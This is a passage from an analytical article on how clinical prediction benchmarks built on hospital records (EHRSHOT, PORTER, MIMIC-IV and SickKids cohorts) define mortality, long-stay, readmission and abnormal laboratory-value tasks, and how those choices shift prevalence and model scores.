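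Harutyunyan and colleagues note that models that predict death typically use only the first 12 to 24 hours of data. They chose 48 hours so that their model could detect changes in a patient's condition. As a result, the model makes no forecast for patients who die in the first two days, some of whom might have benefited most from an early warning.

The end of the window also varies, because only deaths before discharge count. The window lasts three days for a patient who goes home on the third day and two months for one who stays that long. Harutyunyan's best single-task model did worse on longer stays, which is unsurprising because it had to predict further ahead.

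#### Two years of earlier records

For all three outcomes, Jeanselme and colleagues require at least two years of observation before the prediction time. This gives every model some patient history, which makes sense in a test of models that learn from long records. It also excludes patients who are new to the hospital, such as a visitor to New York who has a car crash.

Requiring at least two years of records would probably have excluded a sizeable minority of admissions at the two hospitals that Rajkomar and colleagues studied, where the median record spanned 3.1 and 3.6 years. A hospital that wanted predictions for every inpatient would need separate evidence about patients with shorter records.

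#### Death after discharge

Some researchers use "mortality" for a different event. *EHRMamba* (Fallahpour et al., 2024), a foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV, predicts death within about a month after discharge. A patient who dies during the admission counts as a positive case under the usual definition but not under this one, which covers only patients who left the hospital alive.

The invented patient with heart failure died 26 days after going home, so her March admission is a no for death in hospital but a yes for death after discharge. A table that listed results for both outcomes under "mortality" would compare forecasts about different groups of patients.

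### The seven-day line

Rajkomar and colleagues defined a long stay as at least seven days because this was roughly the 75th percentile for most services in their data. Harutyunyan and colleagues sorted stays into ten groups and separated those of over a week because, they say, hospitals treat stays of more than one or two weeks as extreme outliers, and predicting one would trigger special measures. Neither reason implies that anything changes for the patient on the seventh day.

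At other hospitals, the same cutoff selects a different share of patients. It falls at about the 84th percentile in Guo's SickKids cohort and the 72nd in MIMIC, so selecting the longest quarter of stays at SickKids would have required a lower cutoff. Setting a separate cutoff for each hospital would keep prevalence equal but make the outcome harder to explain. A fixed number of days has the advantage of representing the same amount of bed use at every hospital.

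Length of stay differs even more between services within one hospital. A week is long after a routine appendix operation but short after a bone marrow transplant. A model can therefore score well partly by inferring the type of treatment, which the staff already know. Measuring each stay against the usual length for that treatment would remove much of this advantage.

#### How waiting changes the prevalence

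A later prediction time excludes more short stays from the cohort. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, of which 30 end in death and 200 last at least a week. By midnight on the first day, 150 patients have gone home and five have died. By 48 hours, another 250 have gone home and five more have died.

| Prediction time | Patients still in hospital | Later deaths | Long stays |
|---|---|---|---|
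| On admission | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 200 (20.0%) |
| Midnight ending the admission day | 845 | 25 (3.0%) | 200 (23.7%) |
| 48 hours after admission | 590 | 20 (3.4%) | 200 (33.9%) |

The prevalence of death hardly changes in this example because early deaths drop out along with early discharges. For long stay, every patient who drops out is a negative case, so the prevalence rises from 20% to 34% without any change in the hospital. The 75th percentile in Rajkomar's study also depends on a similar rule, since the researchers left out stays of under 24 hours. If they had included these stays, seven days would have been at a higher percentile.

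#### What counts as seven days

Jeanselme and colleagues define a long stay as more than seven days, while the other benchmarks in the table define it as at least seven. This makes almost no difference if a program measures stays to the minute, but if it counts whole days, every patient with a recorded stay of exactly seven days gets a different label.

A bigger difference is that Harutyunyan and colleagues forecast the time left in intensive care, whereas the other teams measure the whole hospital stay. A patient who spends three days in intensive care and nine more on a ward has a short stay by the first measure and a long one by the second. Harutyunyan's team reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a yes-or-no version of the forecast and called it comparable to Rajkomar's 0.85 and 0.86, although the models were predicting different outcomes.

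### Patients who die early

A patient who dies on the third day has a three-day stay. Under every long-stay definition in the table, that patient counts as not having a long stay, just like someone who recovered and went home on the third day. Rajkomar and colleagues measure the time from admission to discharge and count death as a form of discharge.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the forecast. A bed manager needs to know when a bed will be free, whether the patient recovers or dies. But Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe length of stay as a measure of how ill a patient is, and for that purpose the label is badly wrong because it groups some of the sickest patients with the healthiest. If better treatment kept the patient alive until the tenth day, the label would change from no to yes, so better care would look like a worse outcome.

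Early deaths make up a fairly small share of short stays outside intensive care. In Guo's MIMIC cohort, 31,840 patients had short stays and 1,599 patients died at some point, so the share is at most 5%. At SickKids, it is at most 0.7%.

When models differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC, early deaths can matter even if they are just 5% of the patients without a long stay. Suppose a model ranks a random long-stay patient above a random patient who went home early 83% of the time. Patients close to death look very ill, so suppose it ranks the long-stay patient above one who died early only 30% of the time. The overall AUROC is then 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.80. The early deaths lower the AUROC by nearly 0.03, which is about the difference between the pretrained models and the baseline in Guo's study. The drop might be larger for a model that is better at recognising severe illness.

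#### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to exclude from the long-stay task everyone who dies in hospital. The model then predicts how long patients will stay if they survive. However, nobody knows on the first evening who will survive, so the test cohort would no longer match the patients a hospital would use the model on.

Researchers could also ask whether the patient will go home alive within seven days, which groups early deaths and long stays together as bad outcomes. That would suit a forecast of severity, but a bed manager could not tell from a predicted bad outcome whether the bed would be free.

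A third option is to model death as a competing event, meaning an event that prevents another one from happening. For each day k, the model estimates two chances for a patient who is still in hospital that morning: d(k), the chance of dying that day, and a(k), the chance of going home alive that day. The chance of still being in hospital after seven days is the product

S(7) = [1 − d(1) − a(1)] × [1 − d(2) − a(2)] × … × [1 − d(7) − a(7)]

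The chance of dying within the week is the sum of S(k − 1) × d(k) over the seven days, where S(0) = 1. The chance of going home alive is the same sum with a(k) in place of d(k). The three chances add up to 1.

If one patient has a 10% chance of dying and a 10% chance of going home each day, and a second has no chance of dying and a 20% chance of going home each day, both have a 21% chance (0.8^7) of a long stay. But the first has a 40% chance of dying within the week, while the second has a 79% chance of going home. A perfect yes-or-no model of long stay would give both patients the same score, whereas a competing-event model would show that the first needs urgent attention.

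Separating deaths from discharges requires little extra data, because the record already shows whether a stay ended in death. It does complicate the benchmark, since researchers would have to score three probabilities instead of one. A label with three values (died within a week, went home within a week, still in hospital) would be a reasonable compromise.

### Readmission within 30 days

The 30-day window comes from American health policy. In 2009 Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, began publishing hospitals' 30-day readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Medicare began cutting its payments in October 2012 to hospitals with more readmissions than expected for certain conditions. The maximum cut has been 3% since October 2014. The usual argument for 30 days is that the hospital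 can still influence what happens in that period, whereas later readmissions depend more on the patient's illness and life at home.

Rajkomar and colleagues refer to this history when they call readmission a standard measure of the quality of care. But Medicare's penalties cover particular groups of mostly older patients, while benchmarks apply the same 30-day window to nearly everyone. SickKids treats children in Canada, where Medicare's penalties do not apply. The window may still be useful there, but it needs a different justification.

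#### Planned and unplanned returns

Medicare's measures leave out planned readmissions, such as a return for scheduled chemotherapy, because they are not a sign of poor care. Rajkomar and colleagues also count only unplanned readmissions, but they found no standard definition of "unplanned", so they modified Medicare's. They count each readmission once, and only if the patient came back to the same hospital. Under these rules, 12.9% of stays were followed by a readmission.

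Jeanselme and colleagues count readmissions for any cause, and the definitions used at Stanford and SickKids do not separate out planned returns either. This could matter a great deal at a children's hospital that treats cancer, where some children go home between rounds of chemotherapy and come back on a planned date. A model can predict many of these returns from the treatment, but the staff already know about them. Planned returns may partly explain why the readmission prevalence at SickKids is 17.1% in *PORTER*.

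Rajkomar and colleagues also kept patients who left hospital against medical advice, whom readmission studies typically exclude. They did so because the model makes its prediction on the first day, when there is no way to tell who will later leave against advice.

#### Admission or discharge

A readmission forecast made at discharge can use data from the whole hospital stay, while one made at admission can use less data but gives staff more time to prepare. Rajkomar and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 at admission, 0.74 and 0.73 after 24 hours, and 0.77 and 0.76 at discharge, a gain of about 0.04 from admission to discharge.

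That makes a contradiction in the EHRSHOT documents important. Wornow and colleagues set the prediction time for readmission at 11:59 pm on the day of admission in their written definition, but on the day of discharge in their table of prediction windows. EHRSHOT's web page gives the day of admission. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how much of a patient's history a model should read, includes both versions in the same appendix.

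The researchers more likely meant the discharge day, because the written definition leaves out cases in which the patient returns on that day. This exclusion makes sense if the model makes its prediction at the end of the day, when such a return has already happened, but it would be odd for a prediction made at admission. The released label files give a prediction time for every case, so anyone with access to the data can check, and should do so before comparing an EHRSHOT readmission score with one from another benchmark.

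*PORTER* makes its forecast the night before discharge, so a hospital using it would need to know a day ahead who was going home. Staff often have an expected discharge date, but it can change, and the benchmark uses the actual date.

#### Patients who cannot return

Death is also a competing event for readmission. A patient who dies at home a week after discharge cannot be readmitted, but a simple label rule gives that patient the same negative label as one who recovers fully. Jeanselme and colleagues require 30 days of follow-up after discharge, so they do not count patients who disappear from the record as successes.

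Patients who die during the first admission should not be in the readmission cohort. Guo's rule removes them because they die before the prediction time, which is the end of the discharge day. *PORTER* uses the same kind of rule, but its prediction time is the night before discharge. Patients who die in hospital are recorded as discharged on the day they die, so their deaths come after the prediction time and they stay in the cohort.

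*PORTER* seems to have included in-hospital deaths in its readmission task. In MIMIC, it has 58,513 admissions in its death task and 58,512 in its readmission task. Removing the 1,741 admissions that ended in death should have made the second number much lower. About 3% of the admissions in the readmission task therefore seem to be for patients who died and could not return. A model can improve its score by giving dying patients a low risk of readmission.

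### One admission per patient or all of them

Guo and colleagues picked one admission at random for each patient who had several. *PORTER*, from the same Toronto group, includes every eligible admission. Picking one admission per patient keeps the cases independent, which simplifies the statistics, and stops a few very frequent patients from dominating the results. But a hospital would run its model on every admission, and frequent patients may be the ones it most wants to help. Using all admissions is therefore closer to practice, but researchers then need to account for repeated patients when they calculate uncertainty.

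Prevalence can be higher or lower when counted by patient instead of by admission. In EHRSHOT, 25.3% of admissions are long stays, but 33% of patients have at least one. The cohort is enriched for rare outcomes, so neither figure describes Stanford as a whole.

The effect seems to be largest for readmission in MIMIC. Guo and colleagues and *PORTER* both use adult inpatients from MIMIC-IV version 1.0, and both include 44,055 patients. Guo and colleagues report 259 readmissions among those patients, or 0.6%, while *PORTER* has 3,143 among 58,512 admissions, or 5.4%. Guo's cohort therefore seems to contain one randomly chosen *PORTER* admission per patient, and the other two outcomes can serve as a check on this.

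| MIMIC-IV | All admissions (*PORTER*) | One per patient (Guo and colleagues) | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 58,513 | 44,055 | 75% |
| Deaths in hospital | 1,741 | 1,599 | 92% |
| Long stays | 17,218 | 12,215 | 71% |
| Readmissions | 3,143 | 259 | 8% |

The first three rows are close to what random sampling should produce. Sampling keeps three-quarters of the admissions and a similar share of the long stays. It keeps a larger share of the deaths, probably because many of the patients who died had only one admission. The prevalence of death therefore rises from 3.0% to 3.6%.

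Sampling one admission per patient should remove many readmissions. A patient who came back has at least two admissions, so the chance of picking the one just before the return is at most half. That would leave at most about 1,570 readmissions, or 3.6% of patients. If the patients who came back had four admissions each, about 790 would remain.

Sampling alone could reduce the figure to 259 only if a typical return belonged to a patient with about 12 admissions, but the average in this cohort is 1.3. A small group of patients with extremely frequent admissions could produce this result, but it seems unlikely. The same calculation for SickKids gives about five admissions, which is plausible for children with cancer or other chronic diseases, although the two SickKids cohorts also cover different years.

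Something else probably contributes to the gap in MIMIC, and same-day returns are the most obvious candidate. Guo and colleagues exclude patients who come back before midnight on the day of discharge, while *PORTER* can count these returns because its prediction time is earlier. Hospitals sometimes close one admission record and open another when a patient moves between services, which would look like a discharge and an immediate return. If MIMIC contains many such pairs, *PORTER* would count them as readmissions and Guo's team would not. The two studies may also differ in which kinds of visit they accept as a return. Researchers with access to MIMIC-IV could check these explanations by applying both label rules to the same admissions.

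The low count makes one set of results hard to use. Guo's MIMIC data contain 259 readmissions, only about 39 of them in the test set. The baseline's AUROC on this task was 0.619, with a confidence interval from 0.514 to 0.719, so the model might be barely better than guessing or reasonably good. At SickKids, where the test set has about 340 readmissions, the same kind of model scored 0.783, with an interval from 0.755 to 0.809. Guo and colleagues still give the MIMIC readmission score the same weight as the others when they average over their eight tasks.

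## Cut-offs for abnormal laboratory values

To turn a blood test into a yes-or-no task, researchers have to choose a cut-off, the value beyond which a result counts as abnormal. EHRSHOT and the 2023 study by Guo and colleagues use the same five tests, and for each test they count only high values or only low values as abnormal.

| Test | What it measures | Condition predicted | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
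| Glucose | Sugar in the blood, the brain's main fuel | Low (hypoglycaemia) | Confusion, seizures, coma |
| Sodium | A salt that controls how water divides between blood and cells | Low (hyponatraemia) | Water enters brain cells and the brain swells |
| Potassium | A salt that the heart needs for its electrical rhythm | High (hyperkalaemia) | The heart can lose its rhythm and stop |
| Haemoglobin | The protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen | Low (anaemia) | Organs get too little oxygen |
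| Platelets | Cell fragments that start blood clots | Low (thrombocytopenia) | Heavy bleeding, sometimes in the brain |

The opposite extremes can also be dangerous. Very low potassium, for example, also disturbs the heart's rhythm. In 2026, Guo, Lee and colleagues used both high and low values for all five tests, which gives the ten laboratory tasks in their MIMIC set.

### Three ways to draw the line

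Guo and colleagues count only severe results. Wornow and colleagues sort each laboratory result in EHRSHOT into one of four grades, from normal to severe. Their severe grade begins at the same five values that Guo and colleagues use, as expected given that the two teams overlap.

| Test | Severe (both teams) | EHRSHOT moderate | EHRSHOT mild | EHRSHOT normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mmol/L | below 3 | 3 to 3.5 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 3.9 or more |
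| Sodium, mmol/L | below 125 | 125 to 130 | 130 to 135 | 135 or more |
| Potassium, mmol/L | above 7 | 6 to 7 | 5.5 to 6 | 5.5 or less |
| Haemoglobin, g/L | below 70 | 70 to 110 | 110 to 120 | 120 or more |
| Platelets, billion/L | below 50 | 50 to 100 | 100 to 150 | 150 or more |

Most later work on EHRSHOT merges the grades into normal and abnormal, as Wornow's team did in their first experiments. In *Context Clues*, Wornow and colleagues again predict only whether a result "will be abnormal", and Liao and colleagues evaluate the same five tasks as binary classification.

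Guo, Lee and colleagues use the hospital's own reference range, the interval its laboratory reports as normal, instead of fixed numbers. They call a result abnormal if it falls outside that range. They apply SickKids ranges at SickKids and separate ranges in MIMIC. *PORTER* follows the same rule for its laboratory tasks and defines more of these tasks in MIMIC.

Laboratories usually set a reference range to cover the central 95% of healthy people, so about 2.5% of healthy people fall below it and 2.5% above. A value outside the range is therefore unusual but not necessarily harmful. Repeated testing makes an unusual result more likely. If a healthy person had ten independent tests, the chance of at least one result below the range would be 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. One person's results tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of tests.

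Reference ranges have an advantage in a children's hospital, because normal values change with age. Normal values can also differ by sex. EHRSHOT uses 120 g/L as the lower limit of normal haemoglobin for everyone, although doctors commonly use 130 g/L for men, so a man's result of 125 g/L counts as normal. However, hospitals' reference ranges can differ, so the same blood result can get different labels at two hospitals.

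### Where the severe cut-offs come from

Guo and colleagues cite sources for all of their five cut-offs except the one for platelets, and three of the four sources are about children. They cite 2018 consensus guidelines on children and adolescents with diabetes for glucose, a 2013 review on infants and children for potassium, and a 2017 review of anaemia in children for haemoglobin. The source for sodium is a 2014 European guideline for adults.

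They then apply all five cut-offs at both hospitals, although the median age is 7 in their SickKids cohort and 56 in their MIMIC cohort. As a result, most of the cut-offs used for adults come from paediatric sources, and the sodium cut-off used for children comes from an adult source. This age mismatch matters more for some tests than for others.

#### Glucose and sodium

The glucose cut-off suits adults with diabetes as well as children. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (Osher and Kost, 2026) summarises the American Diabetes Association's current guidance, which defines level 1 hypoglycaemia as glucose from 54 up to 70 mg/dL (3.0 to 3.9 mmol/L). Level 2 is below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the patient needs immediate treatment. A Chinese study, *Incidence and factors associated with hypoglycemia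 in newly diagnosed hospitalized children*, uses the same two boundaries.

*Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* uses a different grading system, which reserves "severe" for glucose values below 40 mg/dL (about 2.2 mmol/L). Under that system, many of the results that Guo and colleagues count as severe would be moderate.

Converting units can also move results across a boundary. American laboratories usually report glucose in whole mg/dL, and 1 mg/dL is 0.05551 mmol/L. A result of exactly 54 mg/dL converts to 2.998 mmol/L, so a program that doesn't round will count it as below 3 mmol/L, although it is not below 54 mg/dL. Similarly, 70 mg/dL converts to 3.886 mmol/L, which would be mildly low under EHRSHOT's rule but not low under the American guidance.

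The European guideline calls sodium below 125 mmol/L "profound" and uses "severe" for the patient's symptoms. This distinction matters for treatment because someone whose sodium has drifted down to 122 over several months may feel fairly well, while someone whose sodium has dropped to 126 in a day may have seizures. A single cut-off at 125 would label only the first patient as positive.

#### Potassium, haemoglobin and platelets

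The potassium cut-off is the least suitable for adults. British guidelines class potassium as severely high from 6.5 mmol/L in adults, so the benchmark's cut-off of 7 misses some patients who need emergency treatment. A higher cut-off can be justified for small children because infants normally have more potassium in their blood than adults do, and because a difficult blood draw can burst red cells and release potassium into the sample. This may partly explain why potassium above 7 is about as common at SickKids as in MIMIC, while the other four severe results are more common in MIMIC.

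For haemoglobin, the World Health Organization sets the limit for severe anaemia at 70 g/L in young children and pregnant women, but at 80 g/L in other adults. A cut-off of 70 g/L still makes sense for adults because it matches a common threshold for blood transfusion.

The platelet cut-off has no cited source but is conventional. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* (Shah, Dohner and colleagues, 2025) also associates a count below 50 billion per litre with severe thrombocytopenia.

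### Values at which hospitals act

Hospitals keep their own lists of critical limits, and when a result passes one, the laboratory must urgently contact the responsible doctor or nurse, often by phone. *Critical insights* traces this practice to George Lundberg in 1972 and cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of these alerts changed a clinical decision or treatment. Critical limits are therefore more closely tied to decisions than reference ranges.

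Shah and colleagues collected the lists from 50 major American medical centres and compared them with surveys from the early 1990s. *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* gives the limits at five hospitals in Kuwait. The table shows these limits beside the severe cut-offs and common treatment thresholds.

| Test | Severe cut-off | When doctors treat | When the laboratory calls |
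|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mmol/L | below 3 | At once below 3.0 | 2.8 (US median) |
| Sodium, mmol/L | below 125 | Depends on symptoms and speed of fall | 120 (all five Kuwaiti hospitals) |
| Potassium, mmol/L | above 7 | As an emergency from about 6.5, or earlier if the heart's rhythm changes | 6.2 to 6.6 (Kuwait) |
| Haemoglobin, g/L | below 70 | Transfusion below 70 for most stable patients, about 80 with heart disease | 60 (US median) |
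| Platelets, billion/L | below 50 | Transfusion below 10 after chemotherapy without bleeding, below 50 before major surgery | 20 (US median) |

For glucose, sodium, haemoglobin and platelets, the severe cut-off is less extreme than the critical limit, so a patient becomes a positive case in the benchmark before the laboratory would call clinical staff. For potassium, the severe cut-off is more extreme, so a patient counts as positive only after passing the critical limit and worsening further. Staff may already have started treatment by then, so the label partly depends on whether the treatment came in time.

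This is a weakness in the potassium task because potassium alerts are common. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* (Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,723 critical values in six months, 17.6% of them for high or low potassium. A task with a cut-off of 6.5 would be closer to the results that staff already treat as urgent.

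#### Why critical limits vary

Hospitals disagree about critical limits, so benchmark designers could not just copy one hospital's list. Osher and Kost gathered lists from 417 American hospitals and studied the limits for bedside tests. The 73 hospitals with a limit for low glucose set it anywhere from 40 to 70 mg/dL, with 51 below 54 mg/dL, 15 at 54 and seven higher. For haemoglobin, 16 of 23 hospitals set the limit below 70 g/L, so a patient at those hospitals could need a transfusion under common practice without triggering an urgent call.

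Critical limits also change over time. Shah and colleagues found that the median limit for platelets fell from 30 to 20 billion per litre between 1990 and 2024. The median for haemoglobin fell from 70 to 60 g/L, although that change was not statistically significant. They suggest that some hospitals lowered their limits to avoid unnecessary transfusions. When setting limits, hospitals may also consider how many calls their staff can handle, as well as how dangerous a value is.

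According to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, accreditation bodies have no standard set of limits, so pathologists and clinicians at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok discuss and agree on theirs every one to two years. The doctors who receive the calls may prefer different limits. In *Clinician’s opinion about critical risk results*, a survey at one Croatian hospital, physicians proposed less extreme limits for platelets and haemoglobin than those in use, presumably so they could intervene earlier.

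A benchmark could still use cut-offs at which clinicians act, but its designers would need to specify the action. For platelets, a cut-off of 10 would suit decisions about preventive transfusion, 20 would match a typical American critical limit, and 50 would suit planning for surgery.

### How the cut-off changes prevalence

Moving from severe cut-offs to reference ranges makes every one of the five conditions much more common.

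| Test | MIMIC, severe | MIMIC, outside range | SickKids, severe | SickKids, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | 1.6% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Low sodium | 0.9% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| High potassium | 0.9% | 11.0% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| Low haemoglobin | 6.8% | 43.4% | 2.9% | 22.5% |
| Low platelets | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.9% | 14.4% |

The severe figures come from the 2023 study, which sampled one admission per patient, while the 2026 figures count every eligible admission. The SickKids data also cover different years. In MIMIC, however, the same difference in sampling changed the prevalence of death and long stay by less than two percentage points, so most of the rise from 0.9% to 15.4% for sodium probably comes from the cut-off.

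The change in prevalence between the two cut-off rules also varies by test. In MIMIC, prevalence rises about fourfold for glucose, sixfold for haemoglobin and seventeenfold for sodium. An average over the five tests therefore reflects a different mix of mild and severe illness under each rule.

Prevalence affects how useful an alert can be. The model in the earlier example flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. For haemoglobin below 70 g/L in MIMIC, it would raise about 1.7 false alarms for each true one. For haemoglobin below the reference range, it would raise only one false alarm for every six true ones, but most of those true alarms would be for mild anaemia, which is common in hospital and often needs no urgent response.

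Severe cut-offs leave few positive cases, which makes estimates of model performance imprecise. Only 92 SickKids patients in the 2023 study had sodium below 125, which leaves about 14 in the test set. The count-based baseline scored an AUROC of 0.783 on this task, with a confidence interval from 0.579 to 0.957, so its true performance could be anywhere from poor to excellent. When the reference range defines low sodium instead, SickKids has 7,330 admissions with it. Researchers who want to compare models precisely therefore have a good reason to prefer the milder cut-off, even if clinicians care more about the severe one.

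#### Patients who are already abnormal

The cut-off also changes which admissions are in the cohort, because both Toronto studies exclude those in which the outcome has happened by the prediction time. This rule excludes many admissions if the outcome is any result outside the reference range, but few if it is a severe result.

In the 2026 MIMIC data, the long-stay task has 58,513 admissions and the low-haemoglobin task has 35,499. The other 23,014 (39%) were apparently excluded because the patient already had low haemoglobin on the first day. Including them, about 66% of all admissions had a low result at some point. The same exclusion removes 11% of admissions for platelets, 4% for potassium and 1% for glucose.

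The low-haemoglobin task is therefore to predict which patients will have their first low result of the stay after the first day. These patients all get the same label, though some will have become anaemic in hospital, for example by bleeding during surgery, and others were probably anaemic when they arrived but had no blood count until the next morning.

#### Two sets of figures for EHRSHOT

EHRSHOT's prevalences are harder to establish because its paper and web page give different figures. In the paper, Wornow and colleagues say that any result outside the normal grade counts as positive. Their counts give a prevalence of 13% for low haemoglobin and 14% for low platelets, while the web page gives 69% and 33%. The web page also gives higher figures than the paper for sodium (28.5% against 23.9%), potassium (2.4% against 1.5%) and glucose (1.5% against 0.9%).

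The web page mentions slight differences from the paper because of changes made for public release. But for each of the five tests, both report the same total number of results. For haemoglobin, both report 184,880 results, yet the paper counts 24,625 as positive and the web page counts 127,496.

The paper's table may count only the mild results, which would explain the difference. The label files store each grade as a whole number. If mild is stored as 1, a program that counts labels equal to "true" would find only the mild results, because many programming languages treat "true" as 1. The figures for haemoglobin and sodium fit this explanation. The mild band for haemoglobin is narrow, from 110 to 120 g/L, so it could easily hold 13% of results while the much wider moderate band held most of the rest. For sodium, where most abnormal results are probably mild, the two figures are close.

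Researchers with access to the label files could test this in minutes. They should also check whether the same error affected any published scores, since those scores would then measure how well a model separates mild anaemia from everything else, which is a strange task. For now, the web page's figures fit the stated definition better.

### The next result or any later result

Laboratory tasks with the same name can involve different predictions. In EHRSHOT, the model predicts immediately before a result enters the record, and the label depends on that result alone. In the Toronto studies, the model predicts once, at the end of the admission day, and the label is positive if any result before discharge crosses the cut-off.

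The EHRSHOT forecast covers only tests that somebody ordered, and one patient can contribute many cases. Its 200,170 potassium results come from 5,931 patients, an average of about 34 each. Only 2.4% of these results are above 5.5 mmol/L, but 22% of the patients have at least one such result. Counting patients instead of results can therefore change prevalence about as much as changing the cut-off.

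Many EHRSHOT cases are easy to predict from earlier results. If a patient had a haemoglobin of 85 g/L yesterday and has not had a transfusion, today's result will almost certainly be below 120 g/L. A model can score well by repeating the last value, which the doctor can also see. The Toronto rule prevents this by excluding patients who have already crossed the cut-off, although a first-day value just short of it still strongly suggests that a patient will cross it.

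The EHRSHOT forecast is also of limited use because it is made just before the result appears, when a nurse has already taken the blood and the laboratory has usually finished the analysis. That is too late to avoid an unneeded test, and it gives staff only a few minutes' warning of a dangerous value. Making the prediction when the test is ordered would be more useful and would require changing only the timestamp.

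Leakage is also a risk, because laboratories often run several tests on one blood sample and the results may enter the record at slightly different times. Haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, rises and falls almost in step with haemoglobin. If the haematocrit from the same sample were recorded a minute earlier, the model could infer the haemoglobin result almost directly from it. Wornow and colleagues do not discuss this case, so a careful user should check how close together in time such results are recorded.

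The Toronto forecast gives more warning but little information about when the problem will occur. A predicted risk of 5% could refer to tonight or to a day three weeks away. The forecast also counts patients who never have the test as negative.

Longer stays give patients more time to have a laboratory value beyond the cut-off. If every patient has a 0.2% chance each day of a first potassium result above 7, the chance over a stay of n days is 1 − 0.998^n, which is 0.6% for three days and 5.8% for 30 days. A model could then rank patients fairly well on the potassium task just by predicting who will stay longest. A fixed window, such as the next 48 hours, would reduce this overlap with the long-stay task.

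### One potassium series under each rule

The woman with heart failure from the earlier example had potassium results of 5.8, 7.2, 5.9 and 5.1 mmol/L. Two other invented patients, a man with kidney failure and a woman recovering from surgery, serve as comparisons. Each patient's first result is from the admission day, and the other three are from later. In this example, the hospital's reference range ends at 5.0, and its laboratory calls about results above 6.5, the limit at three of the five Kuwaiti hospitals.

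| Rule | Heart failure: 5.8, 7.2, 5.9, 5.1 | Kidney failure: 4.8, 6.7, 5.3, 4.9 | Surgery: 4.6, 5.2, 4.9, 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any later result above 7 | Yes | No | No |
| EHRSHOT grade of each result | Mild, severe, mild, normal | Normal, moderate, normal, normal | All normal |
| EHRSHOT, normal or abnormal | Yes, yes, yes, no | No, yes, no, no | No, no, no, no |
| Any later result above the reference range | Excluded | Yes | Yes |
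| Any later result above the critical limit of 6.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

The reference-range rule excludes the woman with heart failure because her first result, 5.8, was already too high. Her potassium later becomes the most dangerous of the three, but the task doesn't test whether a model can predict this. The rule also gives the man with kidney failure the same label as the surgical patient, whose highest result is only 0.2 above the range.

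The cut-off of 7 also gives those two patients the same label, this time negative. A model that correctly warned about the man's result of 6.7 would be penalised for a false alarm, even though the laboratory would have phoned the ward. EHRSHOT's merged labels separate him from the surgical patient, but they don't reflect how high an abnormal result is. Of the rules in the table that give each patient a single label, only the critical limit separates the two patients who needed an urgent response from the one who didn't.

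Researchers can apply such a limit to EHRSHOT without collecting new data. Its label files contain the four grades and its event files contain the measured values, so researchers could compare results across several cut-offs. In MIMIC, the same comparison would show whether a model that predicts mild abnormalities well can also predict dangerous ones.

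## Experiments on how the choice of tasks changes the results

Researchers can measure how much task choice matters by scoring the same models on different tasks. Few teams have set out to do this, but several benchmarks report each task separately, so readers can compare the published scores. Many of those scores date from 2023. They are still useful for studying benchmarks, but they don't show how well the best current models predict.

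### Two models on eight tasks

Guo and colleagues scored the same models on eight tasks at two hospitals. The table compares their count-based baseline with the Stanford model after further pretraining on each hospital's own records (the adapted model). The counts of positives are for the whole cohort.

| Task | SickKids positives | AUROC, baseline → adapted | Gain | MIMIC positives | AUROC, baseline → adapted | Gain |
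|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 6,115 | 0.866 → 0.839 | −0.027 | 12,215 | 0.831 → 0.823 | −0.008 |
| Readmission | 2,275 | 0.783 → 0.804 | +0.021 | 259 | 0.619 → 0.673 | +0.054 |
| Low haemoglobin | 1,073 | 0.919 → 0.946 | +0.027 | 2,954 | 0.878 → 0.875 | −0.003 |
| Low platelets | 726 | 0.953 → 0.967 | +0.014 | 1,342 | 0.915 → 0.952 | +0.037 |
| Low glucose | 459 | 0.880 → 0.918 | +0.038 | 719 | 0.790 → 0.837 | +0.047 |
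| High potassium | 352 | 0.749 → 0.822 | +0.073 | 375 | 0.700 → 0.818 | +0.118 |
| Death | 216 | 0.893 → 0.957 | +0.064 | 1,599 | 0.905 → 0.927 | +0.022 |
| Low sodium | 92 | 0.783 → 0.957 | +0.174 | 385 | 0.798 → 0.845 | +0.047 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the baseline beat all five pretrained models at predicting long stay, at both hospitals. A researcher who tested only that task would conclude that pretraining was a waste of computing time, but one who tested only high potassium would conclude that it was worthwhile.

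The adapted model's average gain at SickKids is 0.019 on the three operational tasks and 0.065 on the five laboratory tasks. An average over all eight tasks gives the laboratory group five-eighths of the weight:

(3 × 0.019 + 5 × 0.065) / 8 ≈ 0.048

Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the average gain to 0.042. The low-sodium task affects the average more than the weighting does. Its gain of 0.174, divided across eight tasks, contributes 0.022, nearly half of the original average. The average gain over the other seven tasks is 0.030.

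Whether the Stanford model without further pretraining beats the baseline depends on the task group. At SickKids, it trails the baseline by 0.004 on the operational tasks and leads by 0.046 on the laboratory tasks.

The number of positive cases seems to explain these gains better than whether a task is operational or laboratory. At both hospitals, pretraining tends to help more on tasks with fewer positives. In MIMIC, readmission has only 259 positives, and its gain is similar to those of the laboratory tasks. Low haemoglobin has 2,954, and its gain is similar to that of long stay. This is probably because the baseline learns each task only from that task's labels, while the pretrained model starts with a summary of the patient that it learned from other data.

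Part of the gain may also come from a baseline that is poorly suited to rare outcomes. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 trees with a limit of 100 or more leaves per tree, which is a lot of flexibility for the about 64 low-sodium cases in the SickKids training set.

### How much 14 positive cases can show

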